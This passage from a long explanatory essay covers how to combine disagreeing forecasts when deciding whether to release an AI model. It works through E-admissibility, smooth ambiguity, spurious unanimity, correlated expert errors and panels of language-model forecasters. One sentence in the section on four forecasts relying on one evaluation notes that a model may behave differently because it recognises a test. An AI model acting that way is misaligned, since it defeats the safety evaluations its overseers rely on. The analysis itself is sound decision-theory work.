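E-admissibility, a rule associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, is stricter. It permits an option only if that option is best under at least one distribution in the set. If the set contains just the five forecasts, the rule excludes safeguards, because they are not the best option under any of the five. If the set also contains mixtures of the forecasts, which cover every probability between 0.1% and 60%, the rule permits safeguards, because they are best at 13.2%, the linear pool's probability when each forecaster has equal weight.

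Whether safeguards stay on the list therefore depends on whether the set includes mixtures, and theorists disagree about whether it should. Levi argued that it should, because someone who hasn't decided between D's 3% and E's 60% shouldn't rule out the positions between them in advance. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, who wrote the comparison of the three rules with Levi, have defended sets that leave mixtures out.

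One reason to leave out mixtures of the forecasters' distributions is that a mixture can contradict something every forecaster believes. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance that a model has a dangerous capability and a 90% chance that someone will steal it, and another gives 10% to each. Both think the two events are independent, so news of a theft would not change either expert's view of the capability. An equal mixture gives each event a 50% chance and both together a 41% chance. Under the mixture, news of a theft therefore raises the probability of the capability from 50% to 82%, which makes the news valuable for assessing the capability even though both experts would consider it worthless for that purpose.

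Levi's side can reply that the news is valuable to someone who doesn't know which expert to believe, because a theft is much more likely if the first expert is right. The dispute is partly about what the set is for. If it records what the experts think, it should contain only their own distributions. But a developer that is unsure which expert is right has some confidence in each, even if it can't say exactly how much, and a mixture represents that uncertainty. Representing the developer's uncertainty seems more relevant when it has to act, so safeguards should stay on the list.

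With finitely many options and forecasters, an option is best under some weighted average of the forecasts exactly when no other option, and no random choice among options, beats it under every forecast. No lottery between a plain release and holding back beats safeguards in this way. To do better under A's forecast, the lottery would have to release the model at least 67% of the time, but to do better under E's it could release it at most 8% of the time.

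Lotteries also show why comparing options in pairs can be too lenient. Suppose one forecaster expects losses of 0, 12 and 10 from three options, and another expects 12, 0 and 10. Neither of the first two options beats the third under both forecasts, so maximality keeps the third. But tossing a coin between the first two gives an expected loss of 6 under both forecasts. E-admissibility rejects the third option, even when weighted averages of the forecasts are allowed, because no weighting makes it the best choice.

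### Smooth ambiguity

The rules so far either ignore how much credence each forecaster deserves or, in the case of voting, treat them all alike. The smooth ambiguity model lets a decision-maker weight the forecasters and still be cautious about their disagreement. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, give each option f the value

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])],

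and the decision-maker prefers whichever option has the higher value.

The inner expectation is the option's expected utility if a particular distribution π is correct, where u measures how good each outcome is. The increasing function φ transforms each expected utility. The outer expectation then averages the transformed values over the distributions, using the weights μ that the decision-maker gives them.

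With losses instead of utilities and one distribution per forecaster, the developer chooses the option with the lowest value of

Σᵢ wᵢ ψ(Eᵢ(a)),

where Eᵢ(a) is the expected loss from option a under forecaster i's distribution, wᵢ is that forecaster's weight, and ψ is an increasing function. (In terms of the original formula, ψ(x) = −φ(−x), so a φ that curves downwards becomes a ψ that curves upwards.)

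If ψ is a straight line, the developer chooses exactly as it would after pooling. With ψ(x) = x, for example, the sum is Σᵢ wᵢEᵢ(a), which is the linear pool's expected loss. If ψ curves upwards, a high expected loss under one forecast counts for more than several small savings that add up to the same amount. The table uses ψ(x) = xᵏ with equal weights. Each figure is the loss that would be exactly as bad as the option if all five forecasters expected it.

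| Curvature | Release as is | Release with safeguards | Hold back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, the linear pool | 13.2 | 6.6 | 12 | Safeguards |
| k = 2 | 26.9 | 8.1 | 12 | Safeguards |
| k = 6 | 45.9 | 12.2 | 12 | Hold back |
| k without limit | 60 | 16 | 12 | Hold back |

The choice changes when k is about 5.6. As k grows without limit, the figures approach each option's worst expected loss. Klibanoff and colleagues describe the worst-case rule as the limiting case of their model when aversion to ambiguity is infinite.

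The curvature measures how much the developer dislikes not knowing which forecaster is right. The loss table already accounts for how much the developer dislikes disasters. To find the curvature, someone could describe an option with an expected loss of 0 under one forecast and 20 under another, with equal confidence in both, and ask the developer what expected loss would be just as bad if both forecasts agreed on it. An answer of 10 means no curvature, 14.1 means k = 2, and 17.8 means k = 6.

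Critics can ask why the developer should care about the curvature, since weighting the forecasters already gives it a probability of 13.2%, which it could treat like any other 13.2%. Defenders point to bets like those Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn they know is half red and half black than from one with an unknown mixture, and they have the same preference when betting on black. No single probability of red for the unknown urn can explain both preferences, but a curved φ can. People still disagree about whether these preferences reflect good judgement or a common mistake. In 2010, Larry Epstein presented further thought experiments as a problem for the smooth model, and *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replies that the model handles them naturally.

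The weights raise a separate problem for both the smooth model and the linear pool. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, provide a foundation for the smooth model and study a special case in which the decision-maker believes that data could reveal the true distribution. That belief makes sense for the rate of small earthquakes, but it is harder to apply to whether one new AI model has one capability, since a single answer can't reveal whether 3% or 60% was the right probability.

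### When people want different things

All these rules use one loss table. If the people involved also value the outcomes differently, even a unanimous choice can be misleading.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives the example of a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want their old way of life to end and expect the bridge to end it. The rest want to keep it and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone favours the bridge, but for opposite reasons. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an outside organisation no reason to pay for the bridge.

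An AI developer's board could agree in the same way. Suppose two members are considering a release that will either transform office work or barely affect it. The first wants the transformation and thinks it 80% likely. The second dreads it and thinks it 20% likely. Compared with not releasing, each puts a value of +10 on the outcome they want and −10 on the other, and the release also costs each of them 1. Both calculate

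0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5,

so both vote to release. Yet if the transformation happens, the first gains 9 and the second loses 11. If it doesn't, the second gains 9 and the first loses 11. Their combined result is −2 either way.

If the board averages its two members' beliefs and values, it rejects the option they both want. The average probability is 50%, and the average value of each outcome is zero before the cost, so the board expects a loss of 1. Using the first member's 80% probability instead gives the same result, because the averaged values are still zero.

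Other ways of combining beliefs can lead to the same conflict. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs* (1979), Hylland and Zeckhauser assumed that a group maximises expected utility, that its beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and its values only on the members' values, that it adopts any belief all the members share, and that it never chooses an option when everyone would prefer another. They proved that the only way to combine beliefs under these conditions is to adopt one member's. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish reached a similar result for two people in *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers* (1989). If the two differ in both their probabilities and their values, the only expected-utility preferences consistent with all the preferences they share are those of one or the other.

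Mongin reports that most writers would resolve the conflict by dropping the requirement to respect unanimous preferences. The board example supports them, because it isn't obvious that a group should do what its members agree on when at least one of them must be badly mistaken about the result. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that a group can maximise expected utility and update correctly on new evidence if it keeps only a minimal version of that requirement. The group then has to average its members' values linearly and combine their beliefs geometrically. For the board, the geometric pool of 80% and 20% is also 50%, so this method rejects the release too.

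Mongin considers a narrower rule, under which a unanimous preference binds the group only if the members also agree about which events are more likely and which outcomes are better. This rule excludes the bridge case, but it also excludes some harmless agreements. Suppose two forecasters put the probability that the capability is present at 45% and 60%. Both would hold the developer's model back, and under the loss table they share, every probability between their forecasts supports the same choice. Their agreement still would not count, because they disagree about whether the capability is more likely to be present than absent.

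The narrower rule can also accept an agreement it should exclude, because people may share a probability while holding different evidence, as in the earlier card game. In a similar example from Mongin, two people secretly draw balls from an urn. Mongin's remedy is for them to hear each other's answers. Each can then work out what the other drew, and both will correct their forecasts. Forecasters should therefore exchange answers and evidence before anyone relies on their agreement.

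*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) proposes a different test for cases where people trade with each other because their beliefs differ. This belief-neutral criterion applies one probability at a time to everyone involved. An arrangement fails only if it does worse at every probability in a reasonable range, such as all the mixtures of the people's beliefs. The board's release fails, and nobody has to decide which member is right to show this. If both members used the same probability q, the first would expect 20q − 11 and the second 9 − 20q, which add up to −2 whatever q is.

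However, the criterion often doesn't settle the choice. In the running example, where everyone has the same loss table, no option does worse than another at every probability from 0.1% to 60%, so the criterion helps the developer no more than unanimity did. In the form used for the board, it also requires someone to add up different people's gains and losses, which is manageable for two colleagues but much harder for two governments that disagree about what AI is for.

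### An extra forecaster or a repeated one

Rules that lead to the same choice with one panel can lead to different choices when the panel changes. The table shows the developer's choice when E joins the other four, when a sixth expert, F, then joins with a forecast of 99%, and when E's forecast counts five times instead.

| Rule | A to D only | A to E | A to E, plus F at 99% | A to D, plus E five times |
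|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Release as is | Release as is | Release as is | Hold back |
| Unanimity | Release as is | No choice | No choice | No choice |
| Lowest worst case | Release as is | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |
| Lowest maximum regret | Release as is | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Linear pool | Release as is | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Smooth ambiguity, k = 2 | Release as is | Safeguards | Hold back | Hold back |

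Adding E changes the result under every rule except majority. Under the worst-case rule, any one forecast above 40% makes the developer hold the model back. The regret rule is less sensitive to a single high forecast. With A at 0.1%, the developer adds safeguards if the highest forecast is between 9.9% and 99.5%, and holds the model back only above that. F's forecast is close to that upper limit, so the largest regret is nearly the same for adding safeguards (11.8) as for holding the model back (11.9).

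Whether an extreme forecast from a newcomer should change the decision depends on what the newcomer knows. If F has seen the model do something alarming in a test, majority rule is dangerous because F can be outvoted. If F says 99% about every model, the worst-case rule lets someone who provides no information veto the decision. A developer that uses the worst-case rule should therefore decide whose forecasts to admit before it hears them, since deciding afterwards whether to include F could determine the result.

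Repeating a forecast doesn't change the result under the unanimity, worst-case or regret rules, because they depend only on which distributions are present. The other rules also depend on how many times each forecast appears. E wins a majority with five votes, and enough copies of E's forecast also make the linear pool favor holding back, as in Keith's objection to counting heads. Sarma and colleagues discuss sensitivity to the number of available forecasts as one argument against equal weighting.

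Decision theorists have studied the same problem in choices where nobody can assign probabilities to the possible states of the world. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, was an early attempt to compare the rules for such choices by the axioms they satisfy. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives an example with two states. One option is worth 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, while the other is worth 1 and 7. If the states get equal weight, the first option averages 5 and the second 4. If the second state is then described as two separate states, the first option averages 4 and the second 5, although nothing in the world has changed.

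This looks like a reason to insist on rules that ignore duplicates, but Gustafsson proves that such rules have to violate some other plausible condition. The proof carries over to forecasters only up to a point. In terms of losses, it starts with two forecasters and two options:

1. Option a leads to losses of 1 and 2 under the two forecasts, and option b to losses of 2 and 1. By symmetry, they are equally good.
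2. Duplicate the second forecaster. The losses are now 1, 2 and 2 for a, and 2, 1 and 1 for b. If duplicates don't matter, the options are still equally good.
3. Add option c, with losses of 1, 1 and 2. It has the same losses as b with the first and third forecasters exchanged, so b and c are equally good, and therefore so are a and c.
4. But c is never worse than a, and it is better under the second forecast, so c should be preferred to a.

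The third step requires an option, c, for which the two supposed duplicates give different losses. Such an option can exist when the duplicates are two states of the world that only looked alike under the first two options. But two forecasters with identical distributions and the same loss table expect the same loss from every option, so c can't exist for them, and a developer can merge exact copies without running into this contradiction.

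Merging matching distributions may be a mistake, because matching answers from separate investigations are stronger evidence than one answer given twice. None of these rules can account for this, because they use only the distributions and not how the forecasters arrived at them.

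## Correlated forecasters and shared assumptions

Five forecasters who all believed the same report provide little more information than one. Enlarging a panel adds less information the more correlated the forecasters' errors are.

### How many forecasters a panel is worth

Suppose n forecasters estimate the same quantity, such as the year a capability will arrive. Over many questions, their errors average zero, and each forecaster's errors have variance σ². Any two forecasters' errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both forecasters always miss by the same amount in the same direction.

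The variance of the panel's average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

With m independent forecasters, the variance would be σ²/m. Making the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of forecasters, which is how many independent forecasters would carry the same information as the panel:

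m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ.

| Correlation between errors | 5 forecasters | 18 forecasters | 339 forecasters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 18 | 339 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Anthropic questioned 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had 339 experts in its first three rounds. At a correlation of 0.3, the larger panel would be worth only about a third of a forecaster more than the smaller one. (The 0.3 is only an illustration, not a measurement of either group.)

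Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied how much information is lost when sources are dependent and found that the upper limits on precision tend to be "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, found that one more expert usually adds very little if their errors are correlated with those of the existing experts, a result they describe as surprising.

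Economic forecasts suggest how large the correlation can be. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) averaged the forecasts of randomly chosen groups of up to 20 people from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. As the groups grew, the average squared error levelled off at about 80% of a single forecaster's for economic growth and about 60% for inflation. That level is ρ in the formula above, so even an unlimited number of such economists would be worth only about 1.25 independent forecasters of growth, or 1.7 of inflation.

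Diebold and colleagues also found that 5 to 10 forecasters were enough to get most of the benefit of averaging. This is because, under the formula, averaging can at best reduce the variance from σ² to ρσ², and n forecasters achieve 1 − 1/n of that reduction, whatever ρ is. Five achieve 80% of it and ten achieve 90%. The formula assumes that each added forecaster resembles the existing ones. A forecaster who works from different evidence may be less correlated with the rest and reduce the variance more.

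Scientists and engineers on expert panels also make correlated errors. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined 40 panels of at least ten experts, using questions whose answers were known or later became known. For each question, Cooke recorded where the true value fell in each expert's distribution. The mean correlation between experts' results was 0.39. If the formula for ordinary errors also applied to this measure, even the largest panel would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6 independent experts.

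Correlation matters most for decisions that depend on unlikely outcomes. Suppose 18 forecasters estimate when a capability will arrive, and each one's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years. If their errors are independent, the chance that the capability arrives more than ten years before their average date is about 1 in 90,000. That chance rises to 4% if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and to 10% at 0.6. A developer that would change its decision at a probability of 5% would therefore need to know the correlation as well as the forecasts. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* provides a formal model for combining experts' distributions that accounts for this dependence.

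### Common error and visible disagreement

Forecasters' errors would have a correlation of ρ if each error consisted of a part shared by everyone, with variance ρσ², and a part unique to that forecaster, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging reduces only the individual part.

Disagreement among forecasters reflects only the individual part of their errors, because the common part moves every forecast by the same amount. Suppose their dates have a standard deviation of ten years around their average. The same spread is consistent with a common error whose standard deviation is about 3 years if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.1, about 6.5 years if ρ is 0.3, and 20 years if ρ is 0.8.

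Working out the best option under each forecast shows whether the forecasters' disagreement affects the decision, but not whether a shared error would, so five matching recommendations can all be wrong for the same reason. The expert panel's finding that disagreement explained 51% of the variation has the same limit, since it describes the forecasts and not their accuracy.

A forecaster who thinks the whole field may share an error, such as relying on bad data, can give a wider distribution or a less extreme probability, and the separate calculation will then reflect that possibility. The problem arises when forecasters treat a shared premise as certain.

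Agreement among experts is also a poor guide to accuracy. Cooke checked whether experts' 90% ranges contained the true values, and how often each expert's successes and failures matched those of the others. The experts who matched their colleagues most often were usually the more accurate ones in panels that were accurate overall, but the less accurate ones in inaccurate panels. A developer that doesn't yet know the answer can't tell which kind of panel it has.

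### When the best answer lies outside the forecasts

Correlated errors can even make it right to give a forecaster a negative weight. Suppose two people forecast when a capability will arrive. The better forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 1 decade, the worse forecaster's have one of 2 decades, and the correlation between them is 0.8. If the better forecaster gets a weight of w and the other gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

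w² + 4(1 − w)² + 3.2w(1 − w).

The variance is lowest when w is 4/3, which gives weights of about 1.33 and −0.33. It is then 0.8, compared with 1 for the better forecaster alone and 2.05 for an equal-weight average.

The negative weight makes sense because the worse forecaster tends to make the same mistakes as the better one, but larger. If the better forecaster says 2040 and the worse one says 2052, the gap suggests that both are too late, so the best combined estimate is 2036, which is earlier than either.

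This can overturn a unanimous choice. A government that would start building a safeguard now if it expected the capability before 2038 would wait under either forecast. Yet if it knew the sizes of the errors and their correlation, it should start now. (The linear pool's guarantee about unanimous preferences doesn't apply, because that pool requires weights of zero or more.)

In practice nobody knows the correlation that precisely, and a wrong guess makes the combined forecast less accurate. If the correlation were really 0.4, the weights of 1.33 and −0.33 would give a variance of 1.51, and the government would do better to rely on the better forecaster alone. The best weight for the worse forecaster is negative only if the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger one, which is 0.5 here. If all the errors are equally large and equally correlated, equal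 weights are best. Negative weights are also unsuitable for probabilities, since the weights above would combine forecasts of 1% and 60% into −19%.

*Combining Overlapping Information* studies a related problem for probabilities, in which experts' opinions depend on each other because they know some of the same things. Suppose two experts start by giving a dangerous capability a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Both read the same test report, which doubles the odds. Each then finds separate evidence that doubles the odds again, so each ends up with odds of 4 to 9, or 31%.

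Someone who had all the evidence would double the starting odds of 1 to 9 three times, once for the shared report and once for each expert's separate finding, and reach 8 to 9, or 47%. Treating the experts as fully independent would count the report twice and give 64%, while averaging their forecasts gives 31%. The developer in the running example switches from safeguards to holding the model back at 40%, so it would choose safeguards based on either expert's forecast but hold the model back based on their combined evidence. To work out the combined figure, the developer has to ask what each expert knows.

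### Four forecasts that rely on one evaluation

In the running example, forecasters A to D gave probabilities below the 5% switching probability. Suppose all four relied on the same safety evaluation, which found no sign of the capability, and assumed it was valid. E's 60% forecast doesn't depend on that evaluation.

An evaluation can fail in ways that its readers can't see. For example, the testers may not have known how to get the best performance out of the model, or the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the test. Suppose the evaluation has a 90% chance of being valid, and the probability of the capability is 50% if it isn't. A forecaster who originally said p should then say

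0.9 × p + 0.1 × 50%.

The possibility of an invalid evaluation adds five percentage points, which is the developer's entire switching probability.

| Forecaster | Original forecast | Forecast with the doubt included | Best option | Chance of an invalid evaluation at which the choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 5.1% | Release with safeguards | 9.8% |
| B | 1% | 5.9% | Release with safeguards | 8.2% |
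| C | 2% | 6.8% | Release with safeguards | 6.3% |
| D | 3% | 7.7% | Release with safeguards | 4.3% |

All four now favour safeguards. The choice of pool no longer affects the decision either. With E's forecast unchanged, the median is 6.8%, the geometric pool is 11% and the linear pool is 17%, and all three favour safeguards.

The four forecasts are also much closer together. A and D originally differed by a factor of thirty and now differ by a factor of 1.5, because most of each estimate now comes from a doubt common to all four.

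The result is sensitive to the invented numbers. If the evaluation had a 95% chance of being valid, only D would switch. Even at 90%, A prefers safeguards by less than 0.1 units of loss, and D by about 2. The choice matters much more if the evaluation is invalid, because the expected loss is then 50 from a plain release, 14 with safeguards and 12 from holding back.

The four forecasters' agreement would have been stronger evidence if each had relied on a separate evaluation. If each evaluation had a 10% chance of being invalid and their failures were unrelated, the chance of all four being invalid would be 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10 for a single shared evaluation. The developer can't tell from the forecasts alone whether the forecasters used one evaluation or four. Leaving out one forecaster at a time wouldn't help, since the others rely on the same evaluation.

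Anthropic's staff survey was based on the premise that AI can't speed up research dangerously until it can replace a researcher. METR questioned this premise. Surveying more staff with the same form would not have tested it.

### Forecasts from the same trend

Many forecasts of AI progress extend a trend in METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model can complete half the time. In their review of AGI forecasts, Sarma and colleagues report that METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, above the exponential trend.

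Suppose two forecasters both start from an AI time horizon of five hours. One thinks AI will be able to automate AI research when its time horizon reaches a working month (160 hours). The other thinks it will take a working year (2,000 hours). This is how long each would expect to wait under three invented assumptions about the trend in time horizons.

| Time horizon needed | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 8 months | First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less |
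|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 20 months | 40 months | 16 months |
| 2,000 hours | 35 months | 69 months | 24 months |

If both forecasters assume a doubling time of four months, their forecasts differ by 15 months. If the true doubling time is eight months, both forecasts are wrong by more than 15 months, and comparing them would not show the error. Both forecasters may also be wrong about whether long tasks in METR's tests resemble real research.

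The last column shows how much the shape of a curve can determine a forecast. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4 / 0.1, or 40 months. Anyone who adopts this curve will forecast a date within 40 months, no matter how capable they think the AI needs to be.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes separate forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland that use the same model. They can disagree about its inputs, and their forecasts differ, but an error in the model's structure would affect both. The blogger titotal criticised an earlier version of the group's modelling, partly for relying on an accelerating curve with too little support from past data. The modellers accepted some corrections but defended the possibility of accelerating progress.

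In April 2026 both Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their median dates earlier. When two forecasters move in the same direction, each shift helps confirm the other if they worked independently, but much less so if they put the same new data into the same model.

Different forecasting methods can also share errors. Sarma and colleagues find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates for AGI. They call these approaches independent and say that the consistency strengthens the signal. But they also say that the field relies on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, and recommend bringing in outsiders to challenge shared assumptions. Survey respondents and market traders can read the computing models, and they see the same new AI systems as the modellers do. If the three methods' errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.6, together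 they would provide about as much information as 1.4 independent methods.

The largest surveys show that forecasts can shift together by many years. Between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Individual errors largely cancel in surveys of that size, so most of the change must have come from something that affected many respondents, or from a difference in who answered. At least one of the two medians must be off by 6.5 years or more.

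### Earlier estimates and the wording of questions

Survey organisers can also introduce a shared error. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave its 169 forecasters background material with seven earlier estimates of AI risk. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The domain experts' final median forecast was a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100.

People often stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others had avoided going above the 10% estimate for fear of looking extreme. Another recalled that perhaps one in eight members of their group had put their own numbers into the structure of Carlsmith's report, the source of the six steps in Bates's calculation. These are only recollections, and the list can't have determined everyone's answer, since the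 superforecasters saw it too and their median was 0.38%.

A related survey of the public found a far larger effect. When respondents answered with a percentage, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When they gave odds of 1 in some number and saw examples of unlikely events, such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. A government that relied on the median answer would support almost any precaution under one wording and almost none under the other. Surveying more people with the same form would make the government more confident in the answer without removing the effect of the wording.

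Specialists are less suggestible, but wording affects them too. Sarma and colleagues report that the way a question is framed can shift AI researchers' forecasts by 10 to 15 years, even when the event is defined the same way. Changing the definition can have a bigger effect. In the survey that gave 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute this 69-year gap to a difference between the two events, since full automation also requires the economy to adopt the technology. But a job can also be seen as a bundle of tasks, in which case much of the gap may come from wording.

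The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose each description as the best match. The organisers first reported the average answers as probabilities of 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

The share of panellists expected to call progress rapid is different from the probability that progress will be rapid. One expert may be certain that progress will be mixed and that 30% of panellists will call it rapid. Another may see a 30% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everyone will call it rapid, and a 70% chance that nobody will. Both can answer 30%, but only the second expert gives a government reason to prepare for a breakthrough. After critics pointed out the problem, the organisers changed their report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose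 the rapid description.

Critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow scenario included AI that could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, so anyone who expected less had no lower option. One of the researchers replied that the wording "best matching" meant the slow scenario also covered any slower progress, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. The reply is reasonable, but it means people with very different expectations could give the same answer. The researcher also noted that the panel included many other questions, not all of which share this weakness.

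### Who gets invited

A panel's members can share errors because of how they were recruited. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the domain experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Attendance doesn't make a forecast wrong, but people who have read the same books and had the same conversations may share mistakes as well as insights, and counting experts treats their views as independent.

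*Optimal Forecasting Groups* considers groups with different types of forecaster, where people of the same type tend to make similar errors. It finds that the most accurate type should be in the majority in a small group, but the type whose members' errors are least related should dominate a large one.

In an invented example, specialists have an error variance of 1, and the covariance between any two specialists' errors is 0.8. Generalists have a larger error variance, 1.5, but a covariance of only 0.3. A single specialist is therefore better than a single generalist. With two people of either type, the average forecast has an error variance of 0.9. With 20 people, that variance is 0.81 for specialists and 0.36 for generalists. A mixed group could do better still if the two types made different mistakes.

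A developer choosing its fifth adviser on a new model may therefore learn more from someone who is slightly less accurate but uses different evidence from the other four. The new adviser's errors must not be too large, though, since someone who guesses at random also makes errors unrelated to everyone else's.

### When everyone misses in the same direction

Resolved forecasts can reveal an error that forecasters shared. For example, the expert panel's median forecast for the hard programming problems was 14%, but an AI system scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports an earlier finding that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks: MATH (mathematics problems), MMLU (broad knowledge) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). An organisation that had replaced its experts with superforecasters, or the reverse, would still have expected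 too little progress.

The record so far may exaggerate this tendency, because low forecasts can fail sooner than high ones. If someone predicts a score of 33% by 2030 and an AI system reaches it in 2025, that forecast has already proved too low, but a forecast of 90% by 2030 can't prove too high until 2030. Anyone who counts failures before then will find more forecasts that were too low than too high.

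Even someone who counts forecasting errors fairly has to separate shared bias from shared bad luck. Forecasters share a bias if their methods repeatedly produce forecasts that are too low, for example because they always expect progress to slow down. They share bad luck if their forecasts were sensible but an unlikely event, such as the discovery of a much better training method, raised every score at once.

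Suppose a panel's median forecasts are too low on all ten benchmarks it was asked about. If each median had a 50% chance of being too low and the ten results were unrelated, this would happen about one time in a thousand. If a single discovery determined all ten results, it would happen half the time. The formula for the effective number of forecasters also applies to questions. With a correlation of 0.6 between results, ten benchmarks provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones. All the benchmarks on which experts underestimated progress were tests of language models during the same period of rapid improvement, so their results were probably closely related.

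The distinction matters because forecasters should correct a bias but not overreact to bad luck. The miss on the programming problems was 19 percentage points. Suppose that, before this result, bias and bad luck were equally likely to produce a miss of any given size, and both followed bell curves. The best estimate of the bias would then be half the miss, or 9.5 points. If four unrelated benchmarks had each missed by 19 points, the estimate would rise to about 15 points, because four separate instances of bad luck are less likely than one. But if the same luck affected all four benchmarks, the estimate would stay at 9.5 points.

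Underestimating benchmark scores also doesn't prove that someone is underestimating the danger, which depends on much besides a model's abilities. In the running example, the panel's benchmark errors would give the developer a reason to question how A to D judged the model's abilities, but wouldn't show how much to raise their forecasts.

### Panels of language models

A developer can now ask several AI systems for forecasts, or ask one system several times. Repeated answers take little effort to collect, so the developer can easily mistake many answers for a lot of evidence.

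In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested panels of three language models on 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament. Each model made a forecast, read all three models' forecasts and reasoning, and then forecast again. Some panels consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had three copies of one of these models. The researchers scored each panel's median forecast by log loss, a logarithmic score in which lower is better.

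| Panel | Information | Score before reading the others | Score after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

When copies of one model read each other's forecasts, their scores became slightly worse, though not by a statistically significant amount. When different models did so, their scores improved by about 4%, and the improvement was statistically significant when all three had the same information. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies may make the same errors because they share the same training. If so, another copy's reasoning doesn't provide an independent perspective.

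That explanation fits the arithmetic of correlated forecasters, but the researchers didn't measure the correlation between the models' errors or adjust their significance tests for multiple comparisons. The extra information they supplied didn't improve the forecasts, so the experiment couldn't show whether copies of the same model would benefit from exchanging useful facts. Different models may share errors too, since their developers train them on much of the same public text.

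Giving copies of a model different instructions doesn't make them independent. In *When AI Advisors Agree*, Ramdowar (2026) studied an investment research platform on which seven AI "frameworks", all using Google's Gemini models, predicted the returns of shares and other assets. One framework was contrarian, for example, and another focused on power. Ramdowar, who is affiliated with the platform, compared their forecasts with 928 actual returns, each over roughly three months.

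The frameworks' average forecast missed by 10.3 percentage points when they agreed most closely and by 21.1 points when they disagreed most. A forecast of no change in price showed almost the same pattern, missing by 9.9 and 21.2 points in those cases. The frameworks agreed about assets whose prices were easy to predict, and there was no clear evidence that they had any additional skill when they agreed. Across all the assets, they did no better than the forecast of no change.

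A developer could make the same mistake when asking AI advisers about a new model's risks. The advisers might agree only because the new model resembles earlier ones, for which "no dangerous capability" was usually the right answer. Sarma and colleagues used language models from three companies to draft most of their review of AGI forecasts, and said they stayed alert to blind spots the models might share. They checked the drafts against original sources and found wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to papers that didn't exist. Looking for a cited paper is a stronger check than asking another model whether it exists.

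## Tests of whether the decision depends on who was asked

Every test below starts from a list of options, a loss table, and each forecaster's own distribution. Most of the tests need only a spreadsheet. The results for forecasters A to E are calculated from invented numbers, while the climate, energy and AI results come from real experts.

### A table of choices and regrets

The first test is to find the best option under each forecast, then calculate the regret, which is how much worse the option the developer is inclined to choose would do under that forecast. In this example, the developer is inclined to choose safeguards, the best option under the linear pool.

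| Forecaster | Best option | Regret from safeguards | Change in the forecast that would change the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.1%) | Release as is | 3.9 | 50 times higher |
| B (1%) | Release as is | 3.2 | 5 times higher |
| C (2%) | Release as is | 2.4 | 2.5 times higher |
| D (3%) | Release as is | 1.6 | 1.7 times higher |
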